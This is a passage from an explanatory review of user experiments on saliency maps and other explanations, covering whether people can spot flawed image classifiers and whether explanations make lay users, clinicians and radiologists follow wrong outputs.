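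One classifier was sound. Another had learned from photographs in which the researchers had replaced the backgrounds with ones that revealed the breed. A third had learned from wrong labels. The table gives the median ratings for each type of map.

| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained on wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

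The testers firmly rejected the classifier trained on wrong labels, but they overwhelmingly gave its outputs as the reason. They also went by the outputs when they rejected a classifier whose top layer the researchers had randomised and one tested on breeds that weren't in its training data. Someone who knows what a pug looks like can tell without a heatmap that the label "Saint Bernard" is wrong.

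Most testers noticed that the maps for the classifier that relied on image backgrounds did not highlight the part of the image they expected. Some of them still recommended selling it, and the ratings varied widely. With Integrated Gradients, its median rating was the same as the sound classifier's.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from attributions. That seems a little harsh, since the median rating fell from 4 to 2 with the gradient and SmoothGrad maps. But no group rated the classifiers without maps, so wrong outputs may also explain some of the drop.

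The maps could reveal this kind of flaw. In a separate test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on images of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest. The network then classified 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them in training. All 15 attribution methods they tried put weight on the background. So a map can highlight the cue and still leave people unsure whether to reject the classifier.

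The researchers add that people may have relied on the labels because dog breeds are familiar. A layperson can't check the labels on X-rays or radar images this way, and would have to rely on the maps or the classifier's reputation.

### A cue that nobody suspects

Many students could guess that snow was a cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) considers a harder case, in which an engineer receives a finished classifier and does not know what might be wrong with it.

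They built flawed classifiers by adding a cue to training images of one class. In one task, estimating bone age from X-rays of children's hands, the cue for "pre-puberty" was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a slight blur of the background. They counted a classifier as flawed only if adding the cue to other images switched the output to the linked class more than 85% of the time. They counted it as sound only if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue and class.

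They first examined the maps without human judges, by scoring how similar each map was to an ideal one that marks only the cue. A score of 1 means the two are identical. When the tag was in the image, the flawed classifiers' maps highlighted it, but so did the maps of sound classifiers that ignored it. The table gives the scores for a dog-breed task with the same tag.

| Method | Flawed classifier | Sound classifier |
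|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

With the plain gradient, the sound classifier's maps looked more like the map a flawed classifier should ideally produce than the flawed classifier's own maps did. A user who saw the tag highlighted could hardly have told which classifier they had. The watermark experiment with cats and dogs produced the same kind of false alarm.

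A user who doesn't suspect the tag may also look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps for such images don't reveal the flaw, though their figures are less clear. For three of the four methods, the flawed classifier's maps did differ from the sound classifier's, with a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42, which they describe as weak. But a map of a hand without a tag can't highlight a tag, and an engineer normally has no sound classifier to compare the maps with.

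With the blurred background, all four methods struggled even when the cue was in the image.

The researchers then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers for deployment, again from 1 to 5. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. A random group received a warning about possible spurious cues, and the others did not. People saw one of three kinds of explanation, or only the outputs:

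- SmoothGrad maps.
- TCAV scores. The user names a concept, such as a hospital tag, and collects images that show it. The method then estimates how strongly the score for a class responds to that concept.
- A ranking of the training images that most influenced an output.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Flawed, no warning | Flawed, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
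| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV explanations led people to reject the flawed classifier, and only when they had been warned. Without a warning, the classifier's median rating never fell below 3, the middle of the scale, whichever explanation people saw.

The paper's table is somewhat more favourable to saliency maps than its conclusion is. Among people without a warning, SmoothGrad lowered the median for the flawed classifier from 4 to 3 and left the sound one at 4. That is the right direction, but a company whose testers give a classifier a middling 3 may well still deploy it. The training images lowered both medians by one point, so they made people warier without helping them tell the classifiers apart.

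TCAV's success depended on knowing what to look for. The method is good for confirming a suspected flaw but can't be relied on to reveal one that nobody suspects. If the user tests only the concepts a radiologist would name, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores for a flawed bone-age classifier look much like those for a sound one. TCAV can't reveal anything about the tag until someone thinks of it and collects images of it.

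*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown spurious cues, and it proposes a way to score how well any type of explanation does this. But a good score for an explanation method is not evidence of how people will respond to its explanations. The dog-breed testers noticed odd maps and still recommended the classifier.

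### Predicting what the classifier will do

If people understand a classifier, they should be able to predict its outputs, including its mistakes. Alqaraawi and colleagues tested this with 64 people who had a technical background, using a network that detects several kinds of object in photographs. For each of 14 new photographs, people predicted whether the network would detect a cat or a horse, and they received a bonus for every correct prediction. They could base their predictions on 12 similar photographs, shown with the network's outputs. Half of them also saw layer-wise relevance propagation maps for these 12 photographs.

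People who saw saliency maps predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, compared with 55.1% for people who did not. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). The maps did not affect how confident people felt.

Across all groups, participants correctly predicted the network's output in 79.4% of cases where it correctly detected the animal. When the network was wrong, they did worse than chance (50%), predicting 46.9% of the cases where it reported an animal that wasn't there and 36.7% of those where it missed one. Participants expected the network to be right in 67.3% of cases, but it was right in only 42.9%, because the researchers had deliberately included many errors.

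The maps may have been more useful here than the averages suggest. The paper's conclusion gives 49.2% for false detections and 43.8% for misses, apparently for the people with maps. If so, people without maps must have scored about 45% and 30%, and nearly all of the benefit came from the network's mistakes. That would be exactly the kind of help a user needs, although it brought people only up to about chance. (Alqaraawi and colleagues warn that their design doesn't allow firm conclusions about separate types of outcome.)

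In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) had people with machine-learning experience choose between two classifiers. Both were supposed to detect trains and buses, but one had learned from data in which cars, vans and trucks replaced the trains and buses. After seeing 32 examples with both classifiers' outputs, participants decided which classifier was more likely to be right on each of 12 new images. Some saw saliency maps only with the examples, and others also saw them with the new images.

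The researchers also made an artificial "oracle" map designed to reveal the answer. It showed the same pattern of highlights for most new images with the same answer. They intended it to give a rough upper limit on how much any saliency map could help.

| Maps | Shown with the examples only | Shown with the new images too |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
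| Oracle | 72.2% | 75.6% |

People without maps chose correctly 67.8% of the time. None of the six differences from this figure was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The sample was small, with a margin of error of about 10 points on each figure, so the experiment can't rule out harm or a moderate benefit. SmoothGrad had both the best and the worst result in the table.

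The oracle result is discouraging because those maps were faithful, yet participants who saw them were not reliably better at choosing a classifier for a given image. The maps did help people describe the flaw. Of the participants with oracle maps, 41.7% mentioned that one classifier reacted to cars, compared with 16.7% of those without maps and 12.5% of those with real ones.

In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a classifier's output. When the classifier detected no vehicle in an image, blurring did not change its output. Without maps, 83.3% of participants described this simple pattern, but only 12.5% did with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM maps, which may have distracted them from it. One person with Grad-CAM maps suggested instead that the problem was vehicles seen from certain angles.

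Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate a classifier's accuracy directly in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* Their 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology. Each person saw one type of map, with three maps for each of 12 classes of photograph. They estimated what percentage of each class the network classified correctly, and then judged whether it would be right on six more images.

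| Maps | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong judgements about single images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18 points | 37% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21 points | 40% |

Grad-CAM gave the best results, but its lead was small. Its maps also lay over the original photograph, which may have made them easier to read. Every group saw maps, so the experiment doesn't show whether any of the maps helped. Someone who ignored the maps and wrote down the same sensible figure for every class might have come just as close.

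Participants' impressions did not reflect their performance or the quality of the maps. After the instructions and two practice rounds, over 96% agreed that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate classifiers with saliency maps, but participants then got well over a third of the single-image judgements wrong. They also trusted the three types of map about equally, even though Grad-CAM passed the sanity checks and Guided Backpropagation failed them. Equal trust in the classifier itself would be reasonable, since everyone judged the same network.

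### What makes a flaw easy to find

The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but people found a flaw more easily when it was visible, occupied a definite part of the image, was easy to name and was something they already suspected. The snow behind the wolves had the first three features, and many of the students already suspected it.

People can recognise a cue on a saliency map only if the cue itself is visible. The slightly blurred background in the X-rays covered a definite area, but even a perfect heatmap of it would highlight what looked like ordinary background.

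People choose which images to look at and which concepts to test based on what they suspect. The hospital tag was easy to see, but a user who never tested an image with a tag had no chance to see it.

A cue also has to be local for a heatmap to reveal it. Colour, contrast and lighting, such as the sepia tone of the "retro" photographs, give the map no particular place to highlight. Maps can even draw attention away from such cues, so people may miss a fault such as a response to poor lighting. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked people which features they thought the network responded to. With maps, 83.9% of the features they named were ones that a map could highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 54.6% without maps. People without maps more often mentioned colour and background.

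Finally, people need to be able to name the cue, or at least see that it doesn't belong. This is easiest when the cue is a word. When Ribeiro and colleagues let crowd workers delete unsuitable words from the newsgroup classifier, they deleted an average of 200 words, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of them. Nobody could expect such agreement about patches of radar clutter, and the brightness ratio between vehicle and grass doesn't even have an everyday name.

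A flaw is harder to recognise from a heatmap when the classifier relies on a hue, a fine texture or sensor noise spread over the whole image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a real network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. If the scanner affects the whole image, the heatmap could still be brightest on the hip, and a radiologist would have no reason to object. Comparing the network's accuracy across scanners would be a much better way to find the fault.

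## Do explanations make people follow a classifier's mistakes?

Engineers who test a classifier look for its flaws, while most other users have to decide whether to accept its output for a given picture. An explanation could help these users reject wrong outputs, but it could also make those outputs more convincing and lead users into mistakes they would have avoided on their own.

Experiments with lay people have measured both trust and reliance, and the two can move in opposite directions.

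### Reported trust

Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, asked people to imagine that they managed a company's social media and had to find offensive tweets. Each of the 286 people included in the analysis labelled 15 tweets alone, then labelled 15 "very similar" tweets, which were really the same ones, while seeing a classifier's output.

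The researchers used three classifiers, which were right on 97%, 76% and 3% of tweets. They made the worst one by training the best network on reversed labels. Some people saw only the classifier's output. Others also saw four highlighted words, either the ones that mattered most to the classifier or ones picked at random. Everyone then filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire. The table gives the mean scores.

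| Classifier | No explanation | Faithful highlights | Random highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% right | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 76% right | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 3% right | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Explanations did not raise trust in any of the classifiers. Both kinds lowered it for the best classifier, and random highlights also lowered it for the middle one. Accuracy mattered much more, since every group with a better classifier reported more trust than every group with a worse one. Trust that follows accuracy passes the test for warranted trust, but the task made accuracy easy to judge because anyone can read a tweet and see that the classifier got it wrong.

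Papenmeier and colleagues also counted how often people gave up a right answer for the classifier's wrong one. With the best classifier, people did this at 6% of the opportunities without an explanation, 17% with random highlights and 36% with faithful ones. People who saw faithful explanations followed more of the classifier's mistakes than those who saw none, even though they reported less trust.

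This result is fragile. A classifier that is right 97% of the time makes about one mistake in 15 tweets, so each person had only one chance to adopt a wrong output. Each group had about 32 people, so the gap between 6% and 36% is ten people at most. With the other two classifiers, people adopted 7% to 13% of the wrong outputs whatever explanation they saw. Papenmeier and colleagues call this measure's results ambiguous.

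In one experiment, strange explanations lowered people's opinion of a classifier, but sensible ones did not improve it. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, had 60 students watch a simulated classifier, either 95% or 70% accurate, label 40 photographs of cats and dogs. Some students also saw boxes that the researchers had drawn by hand to represent the classifier's reasons. The boxes marked either useful features, such as ears and snouts, or background and nondescript patches of fur. The students then predicted whether the classifier would be right on 50 new photographs, and estimated its accuracy as a percentage.

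Students who had seen boxes on the background expected the system to be less accurate than students who had seen no boxes did. Boxes on ears and snouts made no clear difference. The students with background boxes were wrong to expect more errors, since they had watched the system get just as many photographs right, and the new photographs were of the same kind. But if the boxes had faithfully shown what a real classifier relied on, it would have been reasonable to doubt how well that classifier would do on photographs taken somewhere else.

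Other experiments on reported trust give mixed results. Akula and colleagues asked people to rate their trust in an image classifier from 0 to 9, and those who had seen Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad maps gave lower ratings than those who had seen no explanation. In the loan experiment described earlier, people reported more trust the more elaborate the explanation was. One possible reason for the difference is that people can judge a tweet or a picture of a cat for themselves but can't tell from a loan application whether the applicant will repay.

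### What people do with saliency maps

The psychologist Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, most of them with lay people. In 47 of these, the researchers compared performance with and without maps. They reported no effect in 33 of the 47, a benefit in 26 and a cost in 14. (The numbers add up to more than 47 because a study can have several conditions with different results.)

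These counts are only a rough guide. Müller set no minimum quality standard, and only about half of the 68 studies included a statistical analysis. Some of the benefits may therefore be due to chance, and some studies may have found no effect only because they were too small.

The effect of the maps depended heavily on the task. When people had to judge the classifier, for example whether it was biased, maps mainly helped them with its wrong outputs. When they had to judge the picture, for example which species a bird was, maps helped only with correct outputs. People deciding whether to accept or override an output are judging the picture, so maps may reduce their underreliance but are unlikely to reduce their overreliance.

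Müller also found that people tend to infer that the classifier is right when the map highlights an informative part of the image. In five publications, maps made people agree with the classifier more often without making them more accurate. In one of these, Maehigashi and colleagues found that well-placed, easily interpreted maps led people to agree with the classifier whether it was right or wrong. In another, Cau and colleagues found that people who saw maps agreed more often with low-confidence outputs and less often with high-confidence ones. Both changes are for the worse if the classifier's high-confidence outputs are more likely to be right.

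Akula and colleagues define separate measures for right and wrong outputs but report only a combined score. In their main experiment, people saw 25 images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for 8 new images. Among non-experts, the combined score was 21.4% without explanations, 29.2% with Grad-CAM, 37.6% with SmoothGrad and 46.1% with LIME.

Akula and colleagues conclude that heatmaps such as Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad are not effective at increasing trust, because their scores did not differ significantly from the score without explanations. This is surprising for SmoothGrad, because its score was 16 points higher and the reported standard deviation was under 3 points in both groups. LIME's maps more than doubled the score. But each group had only 12 people, and we can't tell from a combined score whether people got better at predicting the classifier's successes or its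 failures.

### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested reliance more directly by asking 320 lay people whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Participants saw each photograph with the classifier's label and its confidence in that label. Half judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the other half judged dogs of 120 breeds.

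One group in each half saw only the label and the confidence score. Two groups also saw a saliency map of the classifier, from either Grad-CAM or Extremal Perturbation, a method that searches for the small set of pixels that gives the class the highest score. Another group saw a heatmap from a separate program that highlights the most prominent object in a photograph without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph.

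The classifier was right on a third of the photographs and wrong on another third. The remaining third were adversarial images, which the researchers had altered very slightly to make the classifier fail. The table shows how often people judged the label correctly.

| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Score and Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
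| Score and Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Score and prominent-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Score and three training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Since about two thirds of the labels were wrong, a person who accepted everything would have scored about 33%. The scores therefore depend mostly on how well people rejected mistakes. On ImageNet, scores did not differ significantly among the three kinds of heatmap, and their averages were close to the score without a map. On dog breeds, people with Extremal Perturbation maps did significantly worse than people with only the confidence score. People with Grad-CAM maps did slightly worse, but the difference was not significant.

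The adversarial dog images are the clearest evidence that explanations can lead people into error, because the classifier mislabeled all of them. People did best on these images when they saw only the confidence score. Adding a heatmap or training images tended to make them agree with the wrong label. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the heatmaps often highlight a broad region of the dog's body rather than a feature that distinguishes one breed from another. Such a heatmap gives someone who doesn't know what a Gordon setter looks like no reason to reject the label.

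A useful classifier would be wrong far less than two thirds of the time, so Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for a normal mix of unaltered photographs. For comparison, they calculated how often a simple rule would judge the labels correctly if it accepted every label above a certain confidence and rejected the rest.

The rule was right 81.1% of the time on dog breeds, and people who saw heatmaps did worse. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps hurt the human-AI team's performance. But people who saw only the confidence score also did worse than the rule, so the comparison doesn't show that the heatmaps in particular caused the loss. At least part of it came from letting lay people overrule a classifier that was better at identifying dog breeds than they were.

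On ImageNet, people who saw only the confidence score scored 84.8%, compared with 80.8% for the rule, and the best group with heatmaps reached 88.8%. But people beat the rule by roughly six to eight points with all three kinds of heatmap, including the one that took no account of the classifier. The heatmaps may have helped by pointing out the main object in the photograph, without giving people any useful information about the classifier.

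Explanations can also improve decisions just by making people more likely to accept an AI's answers, right or wrong. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which human-AI teams performed better for this reason. As in the invented example of the map that always looks plausible, accepting more answers helps only if people are inaccurate enough on their own.

### More confidence, same accuracy

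In most experiments, people see the output and the explanation together, so it is hard to tell which one changed their minds. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the two effects. They asked 27 people to solve puzzles by choosing the missing panel that completes the pattern in a grid of shapes. Each person answered alone, then could revise their answer after seeing an AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was an occlusion heatmap in one block of puzzles and text by a language model in the other.

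| Stage | Right answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made people in this experiment more accurate. The explanation then raised their confidence by a small but statistically significant amount, without significantly changing their accuracy. They were still getting half of the puzzles wrong, so they had good reason to be cautious.

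The table combines heatmaps and texts, so it doesn't show how much of the extra confidence came from heatmaps. Cohen and colleagues found no significant difference in the explanation's effect when the AI's answer was wrong, but with 27 people they could easily have missed one.

A follow-up experiment with 100 people tested each kind of support separately. Everyone got ten puzzles, and some people also saw the AI's answers, which were right for six puzzles and wrong for four. People working alone solved 24.6% of the puzzles, while those who saw the AI's answers solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. Also seeing a heatmap, a text or the AI's probability for each possible answer made no significant difference.

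Cohen and colleagues measured how often people accepted the AI's right answers and how often they replaced a wrong answer with the right one. People shown text explanations accepted 84.2% of the right answers and corrected 16.2% of the wrong ones, compared with 75.8% and 37.5% for people shown probabilities. This would fit the idea that fluent explanations make mistakes harder to notice, but the differences between the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055 for corrections). The groups also saw answers from different models, and some mistakes may have been easier to spot than others.

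### An explanation as a sign of competence

One account of these results is that people treat the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent. The classic evidence comes from requests between people. Papenmeier and colleagues describe a 1978 study in which Langer and colleagues made requests with a real reason, a meaningless reason or no reason. People complied more often when they heard a reason, and a meaningless reason worked about as well as a real one. Langer and colleagues suggested that people complied out of habit when someone gave a reason, without thinking about it. When complying had larger consequences for them, people paid attention, and a meaningful reason worked better than a meaningless one.

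If saliency maps work like this, people should accept more of a classifier's outputs, both right and wrong, when they see a map. A map that highlights random pixels should raise acceptance almost as much as a real one.

The experiments give little support to this version of the account. The random highlights in the tweet experiment, which are close to a meaningless reason, lowered people's reported trust in two of the three classifiers. People did adopt more of the best classifier's mistakes with random highlights than with none (17% against 6%), but in groups of this size that is a difference of about three or four people. The students in Nourani and colleagues' experiment became more doubtful when the boxes marked the background. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, people who saw a heatmap that did not depend on the classifier rejected labels more often than the other groups did.

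Still, people don't seem to examine maps very closely. Müller cites an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which people estimated the age of faces with an AI's help and were equally accurate with normal and distorted saliency maps. Müller expected map quality to have a strong effect across studies, but found that it had little.

A modified version of the account fits better. People may take a map as a sign that the classifier is competent if the map looks sensible at a glance, and as a warning if it looks odd. This would explain why background boxes lowered the students' estimates and why, as Müller found, maps on informative parts of the image lead people to infer that the output is right.

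If this version is correct, saliency maps will increase overreliance whenever they look equally sensible for right and wrong outputs. They often do, because they often highlight the main object whether or not the classifier is right, as Nguyen and colleagues observed. Müller suspects this is why maps did not help people deal with misclassified images in several experiments.

### The cost of checking

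Another account is that people choose which outputs to check, because checking takes time and often wouldn't reveal the mistake anyway. If so, an explanation reduces overreliance only when it makes checking easier or more likely to succeed.

A simple formula makes the idea precise. Let p be the probability, in the user's opinion, that the output is wrong. Let q be the probability that a check would reveal the mistake, L the loss from accepting a wrong output, and c the cost of checking. It is worth checking if

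p × q × L > c

Suppose p is 0.2, q is 0.5, L is 10 and c is 0.8. The expected gain from checking is 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1, which is more than 0.8, so the user checks. If a sensible-looking saliency map then convinces the user that mistakes are rarer, and p falls to 0.1, the expected gain falls to 0.5 and the user stops checking, although the classifier makes as many mistakes as before. If the explanation also halved the effort of checking, c, to 0.4, the user would keep checking despite the lower p.

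The two accounts are therefore compatible. A map can lower p by making the classifier seem competent, and it can affect checking by changing q or c. Explanations are worst when they reassure people without making the output easier to check.

Saliency maps seem to give people little help in checking a classifier's label. A map shows which part of the image mattered, but to check the label "Gordon setter" a person needs to know which features distinguish a Gordon setter from a Bernese mountain dog, and whether this dog has them. Maps can even make checking harder. Müller found several studies in which people worked more slowly or felt overloaded when they had to study maps as well as images. In their review of experiments on explanations, Fok and Weld suggested that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the output, and Müller considers the saliency map studies consistent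 with this. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, go further and argue that experts should test and certify the outputs of AI systems instead of trying to explain black boxes afterwards.

The training images in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment are a good test of the idea that people catch more mistakes when checking takes less effort, because they let people check a label if the difference is easy to see. In one example, the classifier labelled a bee-eater as a lorikeet. Photographs of real lorikeets show a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so anyone can see the label is wrong. A heatmap over the bee-eater gives a layperson nothing to compare it with. On ImageNet, people with training images judged 76.1% of the labels correctly, more than any other group.

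On dog breeds, the same kind of explanation lowered the score from 61.7% to 57.2%. The training images often showed a breed almost identical to the dog in the photograph, and lay people couldn't see the difference. They were still unlikely to find the classifier's mistakes, and seeing three similar-looking dogs made the label more convincing. So whether an explanation makes a label easy to check depends on the user's knowledge as well as the type of explanation.

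The strongest benefit in Cohen and colleagues' experiments also came in a task where people could check the explanation. They asked 80 people to draw conclusions from short texts, using questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was again right on six of ten questions.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Total correct |
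|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

With the language model's explanations, people accepted more right answers, corrected more wrong ones, and did better than the AI alone. A reader can check each step of a written argument against the question, and a step that doesn't follow reveals the mistake. But people still failed to correct more than half of the wrong answers.

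The effort of checking can't be the only factor, though, because the experts' explanations were also written arguments and helped much less. People rated the language model's explanations as clearer. That clarity may have made them easier to check, but it could also have persuaded people who didn't check. The higher rate of corrections suggests that persuasion wasn't the only cause.

The cost account predicts that saliency maps will have little or no effect on overreliance in most classification tasks, and Müller found null effects more often than benefits or harms. If people instead take a map as a sign that the classifier is competent, they should agree with wrong outputs more often, and several of the same studies found that they did. The effects may differ because people differ in how well they can judge the image themselves. People don't need reassurance from a map when they can easily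 see that the animal is a cat, but they have little other evidence when they have to choose between two dog breeds.

Saliency maps should be most useful when something is hard to find but easy to recognise once found. Müller points to older research on visual inspection, in which a system highlights possible targets in an image. Correct highlights consistently improved people's performance, because people can quickly check whether the target is at the marked spot. But when the system was wrong, people missed targets it had not marked and reported targets where there were none. The rest of the image takes as long to search as it would without highlights.

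## What happens when clinicians are shown saliency maps?

Clinicians can check a saliency map against medical knowledge that most people lack. Pneumonia is an infection of the lungs, so if the map for "pneumonia" highlights the spine, a clinician has good reason to doubt the output.

The US Food and Drug Administration has called on developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

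### A pneumonia model that measured age

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this hope with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause.

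All the clinicians first judged two patients without AI. For the next six patients they also saw a model's outputs, and a randomly chosen half of the clinicians saw heatmaps on the X-rays as well. Three of the six sets of outputs came from a sound model and three from a deliberately biased one. The researchers had trained one of the biased models to predict age and then presented it as a pneumonia model. It gave patients aged 80 or older a high likelihood of pneumonia, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age in the bones instead of highlighting the lungs.

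The clinicians were right in 73.0% of their judgements without AI. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Outputs only | Outputs and maps |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Each clinician made nine judgements with the biased outputs, so a loss of 11.3 points is about one extra mistake per person. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed more conditions that the patients didn't have.

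Showing clinicians the maps restored 2.3 points of accuracy, a gain that was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps could have restored more than half of the lost accuracy. But even with a 7.2-point gain, clinicians shown the maps would have been about four points less accurate than clinicians with no AI.

The maps also added 1.5 points to clinicians' accuracy when the model was sound. So there is no sign in these figures that maps made clinicians follow the biased model more. The maps had a small effect on accuracy at most, compared with the large effect of the model's quality.

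This is close to Jacovi and colleagues' test of whether trust falls when the model is made worse. Clinicians relied on the biased model enough to lose about ten points, even when a map showed them what was wrong with it.

The maps also showed the bias clearly. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the biased models focused completely on areas unrelated to the condition, and that the researchers had expected participants to notice this and stop relying on the outputs.

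Differences in training and task may explain why the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment recognised the snow behind the wolves, while these clinicians got so little from the highlighted bones. The students had taken a machine learning course, and the researchers asked them directly whether they trusted the classifier. The clinicians had to diagnose a patient. Müller's review found a similar difference between judging the classifier and judging the picture. Jabbour adds, in the university's account, that clinicians have to understand what this kind of explanation is meant to communicate. Someone who has never worked with a heatmap may see colour on the collarbones without concluding that the model ignored the lungs.

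The study has limits. It was a web survey without real patients, and the baseline cases always came first, so some of the gain with the sound model could come from practice. This doesn't affect the comparison between maps and no maps, because participants were randomly assigned to see them or not. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and were clinicians who treat patients. The Hospitalist mentions that other clinicians might understand the explanations better. Radiologists are the obvious candidates because they read images for a living.

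### Radiologists and wrong outputs

Two experiments with mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, gave opposite answers.

In the larger study, which involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found that neither heatmaps alone nor heatmaps combined with numerical attributes reduced overreliance on wrong AI suggestions. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes this result but leaves it out of the main analysis because people had designed the explanations by hand.

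Saliency maps substantially reduced bias in the smaller study. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI, then with AI and saliency maps. Some of the AI outputs were deliberately misleading. Without maps, the radiologists showed automation bias (going along with the AI) in 36.1% of these cases and anchoring bias (sticking too closely to the first information received) in 33.9%. With maps, both rates fell to about 17%.

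That is a large effect, and it is evidence that maps can sometimes protect clinicians from a wrong output. But it comes from only six radiologists, two at each of three levels of experience, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The finding that the least experienced were the most easily misled therefore depends on two readers. The condition with maps also came last, so the radiologists were looking at each mammogram for the third time and may have noticed something new without any help from the map.

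The kind of map could also explain the conflict. Pesapane and colleagues used real Grad-CAM maps, which may look odd when an output is wrong. A hand-drawn map can look equally sensible whether the suggestion it accompanies is right or wrong. If so, both results fit the idea that people take an odd map as a warning and a sensible one as reassurance.

With maps, about one in five manipulated cases still led to a biased decision. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the researchers suggest that radiologists may misread the heatmap's pattern, give too much weight to the AI's confidence, or fall back on rules of thumb under time pressure.

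Clinicians may also not look at the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues cite an eye-tracking experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, in which physicians paid no more attention to the explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe. This is a problem for any explanation meant as a safeguard, since it has to attract attention when the advice is unsafe.

A saliency map that highlights an AI's findings can't direct a radiologist to a tumour that the AI missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment on wrong suggestions rather than on explanations. When the AI missed a cancer, the radiologists' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% to 39%, and they spent less time looking at the images.

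### True explanations of false outputs

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, studied what happens when both the AI and its explanation can be wrong. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and it was right 70% of the time.

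Everyone worked under four conditions in random order, with 20 X-rays in each:

- the suggestion alone
- the suggestion with a Grad-CAM map
- the suggestion with a written explanation generated by the model
- the suggestion with both

Three radiologists had rated beforehand how much correct medical information each explanation contained, which is different from how faithful it was. A map can highlight an area that really is abnormal even when the AI misidentifies the abnormality. The table shows the four possible combinations.

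| | AI is wrong | AI is right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mostly incorrect | Can reveal the mistake | Can cast doubt on a right answer |
| Explanation mostly correct | Can make the mistake convincing | Can confirm a right answer |

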